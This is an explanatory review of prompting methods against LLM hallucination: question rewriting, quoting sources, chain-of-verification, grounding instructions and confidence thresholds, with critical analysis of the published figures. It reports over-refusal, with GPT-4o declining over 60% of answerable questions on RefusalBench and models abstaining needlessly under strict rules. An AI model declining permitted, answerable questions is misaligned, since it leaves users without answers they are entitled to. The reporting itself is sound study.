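HalluciBot's predictions were right for 69.5% of 22,854 test questions. That is a modest result, because flagging every question would have been right 59.3% of the time, the share of test questions labeled "hallucinatory". The researchers also report an F1 score of 76.0%, which combines the share of flags that were correct (70.3%) with the share of hallucinatory questions that HalluciBot caught (82.6%). Flagging every question would have scored 74.4%.

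These figures imply that HalluciBot flagged about 70% of the test questions. A system that declined every flagged question would answer only about 30% of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered about three in ten of the declined questions correctly in all six versions. HalluciBot is therefore better suited to deciding which questions need extra work than which to refuse. The test is also weak evidence about closed-book questions, since 94% of the test set was multiple-choice.

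Some of HalluciBot's skill comes from knowing the format. Adding the format tag raised its accuracy on a separate validation set from 64.1% to 73.0%. Its predictions also vary widely between paraphrases of the same question:

| Version | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| "What state was the man that Atchison County was named after from?" (original) | 51.3% |
| "What was the home state of the individual after whom Atchison County was named?" (rewrite) | 84.6% |
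| "Which state did the namesake of Atchison County belong to?" (rewrite) | 6.1% |

These predictions are HalluciBot's estimates. The model was trained on one label for each original question, and the labels did not show which of the six versions had failed. If the estimates were accurate, choosing the right paraphrase would almost eliminate the risk.

The experiment does show that wording affects answers. When six instances of GPT-3.5 Turbo all answered the original question, they were right 67.9% of the time on average. When five of the six instead answered rewrites produced without guidance, the average fell to 63.9%. Part of the drop may come from rewrites that changed the question. One original asked what breaks down decaying plant material in moist forests, and a rewrite asked what type of forest such organisms live in, so a correct answer to the rewrite would have counted as an error.

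Supplying the missing facts made a far larger difference than wording did. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered 91.9% of the original training questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, when it had the passage, and 32.9% of a subset of them when it did not.

This experiment's results also cast doubt on the later study of question features. In both papers, 69% of the questions with a passage led to no errors, 23% led to one to three, and 8% led to more. The figures for the other two formats differ by at most half a percentage point. The later paper attributes the answers behind its risk categories to GPT-4o, but they may have come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4o should have made fewer errors than the older model.

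### Rewriting with HalluciBot's help

HalluciBot can also guide rewriting. When it flags a question, the system prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve it and presents HalluciBot's verdict as that of a group of expert critics. In the most successful variant, GPT-3.5 Turbo writes several candidates and HalluciBot selects the one with the lowest predicted risk.

With this variant, Watson and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.7% on multiple-choice questions. This is "Top-5" accuracy, which counts a question as correct if any one of several answers matches the key, so a user would not necessarily get the right answer that often. Five random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 76% of the time. On the same measure, rewriting flagged questions without HalluciBot's feedback scored 92.9%, so the feedback added 2.8 points. One variant with feedback, which produced a single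 rewrite, scored 90.2%, lower than rewriting without feedback.

The researchers also measured the share of flagged questions that HalluciBot classified as safe after rewriting, which was 14.8% without guidance and 51.4% with the best variant. However, the best variant also used HalluciBot to select the rewrites, and selecting the candidates with the best scores raises the scores whether or not the answers improve.

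For closed-book questions, the average similarity between the model's answers and the answer key rose from 41.7% with unguided rewriting to 55.9% with the best variant. This is a larger gain, but similarity is a weak measure of truth because a wrong answer, such as an incorrect birthday, can closely resemble the right one.

### Choosing a rewrite for each question

HalluciBot estimates how risky a question is but not which kind of rewrite would help. QueryBandits, a later system from the same group, learns which kind to use. Cho, Watson and colleagues introduced it in *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) and gave fuller results in a revised paper, *No One Size Fits All* (2026).

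QueryBandits chooses from five kinds of rewrite. The Atchison County question is a useful example because "from" is ambiguous. The county's namesake, David Rice Atchison, was born in Kentucky but represented Missouri in the US Senate.

| Strategy | What it does | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Changes the words but keeps the meaning | Which state did the namesake of Atchison County come from? |
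| Simplify | Removes nested clauses | Atchison County was named after a man. What state was he from? |
| Disambiguate | Makes vague references explicit | In which state was the man that Atchison County was named after born? |
| Expand | Adds names and relevant details | Atchison County, Kansas, was named after the US senator David Rice Atchison. What state was he from? |
| Clarify terms | Defines specialist words | What state was the namesake (the person whose name it took) of Atchison County from? |

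The expanded version looks the most helpful because it identifies the man, but it depends on the rewriting model to name him correctly. If that model names the wrong person, the prompt will contain a false statement, and the answer will probably be wrong too. The disambiguated version narrows the question to Atchison's birthplace, so the answer becomes Kentucky even if the user wanted to know which state he represented.

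To learn which strategy suits which question, QueryBandits treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and has to find out which pays best while playing them. Each strategy is a machine, and the payout, or reward, is a score for the answer that follows:

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × text similarity + 0.1 × word overlap

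The judge, a version of GPT-4o, gives 1 if the answer agrees with the key and 0 if it does not. The other two parts run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the answer's text resembles the key. An answer judged correct therefore scores at least 0.6, and one judged wrong scores at most 0.4. The reward separates right from wrong answers very well, with an AUROC of 0.97 against human labels. It also gives correct answers a higher score when their wording is closer to the key. If the key is "Missouri", the answer "Missouri" scores 1, while "He was from Missouri" scores about 0.93 because most of its words are not in the key.

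The best version of the system uses Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. For each strategy, it keeps an estimate of how much each of the 17 question features raises or lowers the reward, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It handles a new question as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the question's features.
2. For each strategy, the system draws a random set of feature weights from the range that it currently considers plausible. It adds up the weights of the features that are present to get a predicted reward.
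3. It picks the strategy with the highest predicted reward. GPT-4o rewrites the question in that way and then answers it.
4. The system scores the answer and updates its estimates for the strategy that it used.

The random draws make the system explore. Suppose simplifying has averaged 0.70 over hundreds of similar questions, while expanding has averaged 0.65 over only five. The draws for simplifying will all be close to 0.70, but a draw for expanding could easily be 0.50 or 0.80. When it is 0.80, the system tries expanding and learns from the result. After enough trials, the draws for both strategies vary little, and the system nearly always picks the better one.

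The system can learn only from questions that have an answer key, since it needs the key to calculate the reward. Jiang's weighted prompts have a similar limitation.

### What the 87.5% win rate measures

Cho and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o, with about 1,050 questions in each of 16 combinations of dataset and format. The win rate is the share of questions on which a method earned a higher reward than GPT-4o did without rewriting.

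| Method | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.1% | – |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| Always simplify | 68.2% | 50.1% |
| Always disambiguate | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Always clarify terms | 65.8% | 38.2% |
| Always expand | 61.9% | 27.2% |
| Thompson sampling without question features | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| EXP3, another bandit method without question features | 75.6% | 86.5% |
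| Thompson sampling with question features | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The 8.5-point gain in accuracy, from 68.1% to 76.6%, is a better guide to how many errors the system prevented than the 87.5% win rate. GPT-4o already answered 68.1% of the questions correctly, so rewriting could have changed at most 31.9% from wrong to right. Most of the wins must therefore be answers that came closer to the wording of the key but were already right or remained wrong. The win rate also does not reflect the size of any losses. Always simplifying "won" on half of the questions, yet it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

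Even that gain depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only those that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong in one to three of five rewordings, and they tested the system on reworded questions. GPT-4o had therefore already answered every question correctly at least once. The test left out questions that it could not answer in any wording, which rewriting would be least likely to help with.

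When the researchers used the original wordings instead, rewriting rarely improved accuracy, and the bandits that used question features often learned to leave the questions unchanged. Cho and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the benchmark questions. If so, rewriting might help more with users' new questions. Alternatively, the original questions may already have been clear enough, and rewriting may mostly have repaired damage from the earlier rewording. A test on newly written questions could distinguish the two explanations.

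The bandits' scores may also not be directly comparable with those of the fixed strategies. Picking the best option for each dataset in hindsight, either one of the five rewrites or no rewrite, would give an average accuracy of 69.0%. The bandits that ignored question features settled on a single rewrite per dataset in 13 of 15 runs, so they should have scored about the same. But one of them, EXP3, reached 75.6%, and the choice of rewrite can hardly explain that gap.

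If the scores are comparable, matching the rewrite to the question's features contributes little. Thompson sampling with features beat EXP3 by only 1 point, although it beat its own version without features by 4.4 points. A standing instruction to rewrite every question is unlikely to help GPT-4o, since none of the five fixed strategies raised average accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and always expanding the question lowered it by 6.2 points.

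### When a rewrite changes the question

The main example in the QueryBandits papers asks how many integers lie between 6 and 74/5, which is 14.8. GPT-4o first answered 8. QueryBandits then chose to expand the question with a rewrite that spelled out the limits of the range, and GPT-4o gave the expected answer, 9. The first answer is correct if "between" excludes 6, since there are eight integers from 7 to 14, but Cho and colleagues present it as a hallucination. The answer key includes 6, and the rewrite changed the question to match that reading.

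A user's question comes without a reference answer, so a rewriting system has to guess which reading the user meant. If it guesses wrong, it may correctly answer a question the user didn't ask, and the user may not notice. Showing the rewritten question with the answer would reduce this risk. Asking the user which reading they meant would avoid it, but the system would first have to detect that the question is ambiguous.

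Added detail can do harm even when it is accurate. In the regression, excessive detail had an odds ratio of 1.28, though only about 2% of questions had it. In *Who's Asking?*, an irrelevant description of the asker more than halved Claude 3 Sonnet's correct answers. A system that expands questions with whatever it knows about the user could have the same effect, so it should add only details that narrow down the answer.

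For some questions, the text alone gives almost no information about the risk of hallucination. In *Ask4VG* (2026), which deals with questions about medical images, a predictor given only the question had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. Doctors can ask the same question about an easy scan and a difficult one, so the wording doesn't indicate how difficult the scan is.

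## The case for making the model cite text or check its draft

A model can invent an answer even when the question is perfectly worded. DeepSeek-V3, for example, made up dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in response to a prompt that didn't require it to have a basis for them. A prompt can instead require the model to cite a text for each claim or check each claim in its draft. The argument for doing so is that true claims should pass these checks more often than invented ones.

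### Quoting from memory

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) borrowed the phrase that journalists use to attribute facts to a source. They added wording such as "Answer according to Wikipedia." to questions for language models, without supplying any Wikipedia text. Most large models train on Wikipedia and can reproduce parts of it, so the phrase might steer them towards sentences that people wrote and checked.

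To see whether it did, they measured how much of the output matched Wikipedia exactly:

QUIP-Score = 25-character strings in the output that also occur in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character strings in the output

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Wikipedia's own pages score 99.9%, and random documents from a large collection of training text score 17%. For short questions, the model answered first and then explained its answer, and the score covers only the explanation. The table shows some of ChatGPT's results.

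| Added phrase | QUIP-Score, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
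| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

ChatGPT quoted Wikipedia more when the phrase in the prompt named Wikipedia and less when it named Reddit, so the phrase's meaning mattered and not just its length. The phrase that produced the most quoting barely changed accuracy, raising it by 1 point on one test and lowering it by 1.2 on the other. The phrase promising a direct quote lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on both. An older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003, gained more, while the smallest models gained nothing.

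Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers by hand, 50 from each of four score ranges. They found hallucinations in 20% of the answers with QUIP-Scores below 25% and in 6% of those above 75%. But the best phrase raised the average score only from 32.8% to 37.0%, and both figures fall in the 25% to 50% range, where 22% of answers contained hallucinations. ChatGPT also quoted more on well-known subjects, which models tend to get right anyway, so heavy quoting may be a sign that the subject is familiar rather than a cause of accuracy.

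An exact match also doesn't make a statement true. The words "is the capital and most populous city of" appear in many Wikipedia articles, so they match even after the name of the wrong city. A quotation can also be accurate but irrelevant. Weller and colleagues asked GPT-J, a small open model, to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about what "only you" can do (prevent forest fires). With the added phrase, it answered "Only you can remember" and gave an explanation of memory that overlapped more with Wikipedia than the explanation it gave without the phrase. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) later trained models to quote more using the QUIP-Score, which rewards overlap with a text even if the text doesn't answer the question.

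### How one error leads to the next

The other option is to have the model check its draft. The simplest way is to ask it to reread its answer and correct any mistakes, but the answer is then part of the text the model is continuing, so the model is more likely to write something consistent with the answer than something that contradicts it.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It wrongly said no, explaining that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. They use the term "snowballing" for when a model makes an early error and then produces further false claims that it would reject if asked about them alone.

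Researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before showing any reasoning. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly. The researchers then took the false claims from the models' justifications and asked about each in a new session, where ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since all of these claims were false, a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well. Even so, many of the errors cannot have come from missing facts, because the prompts for the flight questions listed every flight.

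Making the models reason before answering prevented most of the first errors. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", they correctly answered every senator question, at least 90% of the prime number questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. About 95% of the remaining failures contained snowballed claims.

Newer open models behave similarly in long answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when the claim before it was unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made far fewer errors. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and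 unsupported claims, to allow for some topics being harder than others. But obscure details can still cluster within one answer, so part of the effect may come from the subject rather than the earlier error.

Models also correct other people's errors more readily than their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error in its own output with how often it corrects the same error when it appears to be someone else's. The correction rate for the model's own errors was 41.4% lower for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All of this suggests that a model should do its checking without seeing the draft.

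### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure on that idea. The same model carries out all four steps, with no search engine:

1. It drafts an answer. When asked for politicians born in New York City, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
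3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. This time it answers Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version, which leaves Clinton out.

The user needs to see only the revised version. The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. The table shows the best variant for two tasks. For the biographies, the numbers of right and wrong items are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the share that an automatic fact-checker found supported.

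| Task | Version | Share right | Right per answer | Wrong per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Draft | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| | Revised | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | Draft | 55.9% | about 9.3 | about 7.3 |
| | Revised | 71.4% | about 8.8 | about 3.5 |

On the lists, the procedure removed about 11 wrong names for every right one it lost. That is a good trade, but the lists had few right names to begin with, and the procedure lost a third of them. On closed-book questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, it raised both the share of the model's answers that were right, from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the right answers that the model found, from 38% to 46%.

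The method works because a model is often better at answering one narrow question than at producing a long list. Llama answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly, but only about 17% of the names in its lists were right. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were right after open checks and 19% after yes-or-no checks. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated, true or false.

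Hiding the draft from the model while it answered the checks helped less than the research on snowballing might suggest. For biographies, 60.8% of claims were supported when the model wrote and answered the checks in the same prompt as the draft, and 63.7% when it answered them separately. Adding a prompt for each check that asked the model whether the answer contradicted the draft raised the share more, to 71.4%.

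Checking also cannot supply a fact that the model has not stored. When asked again for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date. The mismatch could have shown that the model was guessing, but the model had no correct date to give instead. In the biographies, PerplexityAI, a search-based system, was still more accurate than chain-of-verification on the rarest subjects.

### Checking with newer models

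Results are weaker on more recent models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-verification on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Average accuracy on HotpotQA, the most factual of these tests, rose from 80.8% to 83.0%, but ordinary step-by-step prompting reached 83.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, chain-of-verification lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

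Scores on GPQA rose from 18.6% to 37.4%, but its questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests that something other than missing knowledge, perhaps the format of the replies, was holding the models back. Tie and colleagues also found that self-correction methods added little for most reasoning models, which already tend to check their work as they go. Their tests did not include biographies or other long factual answers, where the original method had one of its largest gains.

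The closest evidence on a 2026 model concerns reviewing documents. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model look for them. Its F1 score, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms, was 28.6% in a fresh session that contained only the document, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review there. The fresh session reliably beat the repeated review, but its lead over the single review could be due to chance. That lead would have been statistically significant if Song had included one run of the single review, which was left out because its records could not be traced to the model's own output. The model missed more than 70% of the planted errors in every condition.

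Developers can also train a model to check its facts. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes Gemma-2 models trained on worked examples of such checks. These models achieved a better trade-off between reducing hallucinations and keeping coverage high than earlier methods.

### Answering only from supplied text

Text that the model can read is a firmer basis for an answer than its memory. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. With web search, the average hallucination score fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On legal cases, though, search did not help GPT-5.2, which scored 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

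Developers often put documents in the prompt and instruct the model to answer only from them, and to decline if they don't contain the answer. This rule is easier to follow than an instruction to answer from memory and abstain when unsure, because the model can look for the answer in the text and doesn't have to judge its own memory.

Recent models do follow instructions to use only the facts provided. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions with facts from the database Wikidata. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the right answer. When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.299 if they could use their own knowledge and 0.035 if told to use only the provided facts. Under the same instruction, they scored 0.005 when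 given facts about an unrelated question.

The rule therefore also suppresses correct answers that a model has stored, and the damage depends on how often the search fails. Only 16 of the 43 hardest questions came with facts that contained the answer. Across all 43, the models scored 0.270 with the facts and the strict rule, but 0.427 from memory alone. Canedo could not determine how the rule affects scores when the supplied facts are right, because the rule also changed the format of the replies, and the result reversed depending on how the scoring software read them. As long as the facts needed for the answer stayed in the prompt, replacing the rest with unrelated facts changed the score by only 0.003.

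### Combining the instruction with an automatic gate

An instruction works only if the model obeys it, so Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, added a second safeguard. This "gate" is software outside the model that blocks weakly supported answers. It calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

where A is how far three sampled answers agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if the deficit is above 0.55.

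Hintsanen wrote 50 test items, ten of each of five kinds. In one kind, the supplied text contained the answer. The model was supposed to abstain on the other four, in which the answer was absent, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The table gives the share of the 50 items on which each model hallucinated.

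| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Instruction to abstain | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Gate | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 4% |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone eliminated hallucinations on this test, but each model abstained on one of the ten answerable items, although both had answered all ten correctly without the instruction. Adding the gate changed nothing for these two models, and the combined system needs about 22 model calls per question. Only the GPT-3.5-turbo results support Hintsanen's conclusion that neither safeguard is enough alone, and there the combination prevented just one more error than the instruction did.

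Most of the remaining failures involved conflicting evidence. The gate alone let through answers to seven of the ten items of this kind with both GPT-4o models. If one source gives a company's revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million, a model that always picks $10 million is consistent, stable under rewording and supported by words in the text, so its deficit stays low. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose one of the conflicting answers even with the instruction. It also followed the instruction less reliably in a second test, in which Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions and no text. The two GPT-4o models abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 questions, and the gate blocked all of those answers.

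Fifty handwritten items are too few to establish any of these rates. By a standard calculation, a model that made no errors on 40 items could still have a true error rate of up to about 9%, and one that abstained needlessly on one of ten items could have a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Hintsanen also tested only one wording of the instruction, and only on older models from a single company.

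A larger test found that a model declined answerable questions much more often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a supplied text and altered them to introduce flaws, including contradictions and missing facts. Some flaws were slight enough that the model should still have answered. With one document per question, GPT-4o failed to abstain in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, which fits Hintsanen's result. But it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

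Of the more than 30 models in that test, Claude Sonnet 4 was best at declining for the right reason, scoring 73.0%. When the questions came with several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. An abstention counts as a failure if the model misidentifies the flaw, so these scores understate how often the models avoided a false answer. The scores also show that models often cannot tell a user what is wrong with the text, such as a disagreement between two sources.

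## The case for telling the model when not to answer

DeepSeek-V3 invented three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though Kalai and his co-authors had told it to answer only if it knew. They had not specified how sure it needed to be or how heavily a wrong date would be penalised. The right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone filling in a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing, while a nurse checking a dose may do serious harm. A model cannot distinguish these cases unless the prompt specifies which applies, and benchmarks that score only accuracy have favoured models that guess. On this view, the prompt should state the penalty for a wrong answer.

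### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, the error penalty. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p is greater than λ(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives λ = t ÷ (1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

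For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 90% likely to be right, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% the average is 0, and at 60% answering loses 0.6 points. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

The same rule follows from a scoring system without negative marks, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for an abstention. Answering has an expected score of p and abstaining scores t, so answering is better when p > t. This is the first system on a different scale, since multiplying each of the first system's scores by 1 − t and adding t gives 1, 0 and t. An agent that maximised its expected score would behave identically under both.

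### Open rubrics

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt for each test question states how graders will score the reply. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, the test would favour whichever model's default level of caution happened to suit it. With an open rubric, testers can also give a model the same questions at several confidence thresholds and see whether its caution changes to match.

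In a test of this on four frontier models, the models abstained more as t rose, so stating the threshold had an effect. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they scored lower than they would have by abstaining every time.

The negative scores mean that the models' accuracy on the questions they answered was below the threshold, t. With c correct and i incorrect answers, the total score is c − i × t ÷ (1 − t), which is negative exactly when c ÷ (c + i) is less than t. So at a threshold of 0.75, more than a quarter of the answers the models gave were wrong, and at 0.9 more than a tenth were. Either the models overestimated their chances of being right, or they did not apply the threshold properly.

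### Whether models act on their confidence

A stated threshold can work only if the model has some internal estimate of its chances and uses it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this at Google DeepMind in four phases:

1. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options and no way to abstain. The probability that a model gave to its chosen option, after a correction for overconfidence, served as its confidence.
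2. The models answered the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to raise or lower its confidence.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0%. It therefore lost about three correct answers for every two errors it avoided. The prompt may have made the model too cautious by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

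GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than did the question's difficulty, its topic, or how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The models' ratings of their own confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", also helped predict abstention, though they were a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct.

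GPT-4o's abstentions were still only loosely linked to its confidence, which apparently predicted its errors much better than the abstentions did. Its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. A rough calculation suggests that if GPT-4o had answered the same number of questions but chosen the ones it was most confident about, more than 80% of its answers would have been correct. The actual figure was 69.1%, only about 5 percentage points higher than when it had to answer every question.

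For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged its hidden states for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Shifting Gemma's hidden states on new questions by this difference lowered its abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0% in one direction and raised it to 66.5% in the other.

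The researchers conclude that confidence causes abstention. However, they had sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The difference they added may therefore have included some of the tendency to abstain, which would make the result less surprising. The extra abstentions also raised accuracy only slightly, from 53.7% of answers correct when Gemma answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered about a third of them.

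### The wording of a threshold

The fourth phase is the closest to what a developer could do with a prompt. The researchers told the models to estimate silently, from 0 to 100, the probability that their answer was correct. The models were to answer if the estimate was above the threshold and otherwise to output "5", the option to consult an all-knowing model.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave became more accurate. But it did not follow the threshold literally. In the statistical model that the researchers fitted to its choices, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only 46%. A model that followed the instruction would always have answered in that case. GPT-4o also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining.

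The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The main experiment used a paraphrase that led Gemma to abstain on every question at that threshold. Its wording differed only slightly from the original. For example, the rule began with "should your confidence be above" instead of "if you are more than".

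Rewording the prompt made a model comply that had seemed unable to, which is encouraging for prompting. It also means developers cannot assume that a threshold that works on one model will work on another. Kumaran and colleagues picked Gemma's prompt because it produced abstentions, so the main results for Gemma show what a well-chosen wording can do. The seven paraphrases that did worse are a better guide to the risk of using an untested wording. The researchers also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

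### Splitting the decision into steps

A stated penalty is harder for a model to use than a stated threshold, because the model has to work out the threshold itself. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, divide the task into three skills: answering the question, estimating the probability that the answer is correct, and weighing the expected score. They suspected that models could weigh the expected score in isolation but failed to when they had to combine this with the other two skills.

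Researchers tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, MMLU and MedQA (medical licensing questions). The prompt stated the points for a correct answer, an error and a refusal, and the models reasoned before replying. In one extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers kept the scoring but replaced the exam question with a plain gamble on one of four boxes, the refusal rate rose to between 93% and 99%. The models could evidently weigh a bet when they didn't also have to answer an exam question.

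Wu and colleagues then compared four prompts. The table shows the average score of the six models. A score of 1 means that every answer was correct, and refusing every question scores 0. In the first three columns of scores, a correct answer earned 1 point and an error lost 8, so the threshold was 89%. In the last column, a correct answer earned 8 points and an error lost 1, so the threshold was 11% and even a random guess among four options was worthwhile.

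| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA | GPQA, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question without the scoring rule | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Question with the scoring rule | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Stating the rule or listing the three steps in a single prompt barely helped. Giving each step its own prompt and passing its output to the next helped a great deal when the penalty for errors was high. In one sample output, with a confidence of 0.95 and a penalty of 8, the model computed 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and correctly concluded that it should answer. In another, the model had the same confidence but skipped the calculation and reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

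Even with separate prompts, the models' average score was below zero on two of the three tests when the penalty for an error was 8 points, and almost exactly zero on the third. Poor confidence estimates may be the reason. On GPQA, GPT-4o with separate prompts scored −0.05 with an 8-point penalty but −1.12 with a 4-point penalty. Confidence of around 85% on many of the questions would explain those scores, because GPT-4o would refuse them at the 8-point penalty's threshold of 89% and answer them at the 4-point penalty's threshold of 80%. Its scores without the rule imply that it was right about 52% of the time. Splitting the task can fix the arithmetic, but the decision to answer still depends on an accurate confidence estimate.

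The separate prompts also lowered scores when guessing was worthwhile. On GPQA with the low threshold, the average score fell from 0.41 to 0.36 because models still refused some questions. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.32 to 0.14. This procedure is therefore a poor default for developers who expect users to want a best guess.

### Penalising errors or rewarding abstention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to get the benefit with a single prompt. They ask the model to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and tell it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. A system prompt adds five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

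With a penalty of λ for an error and a reward of γ for abstaining, answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) is greater than γ. The threshold is therefore

t = (λ + γ) ÷ (1 + λ)

For the points above, that is 1.4 ÷ 2, or 70%.

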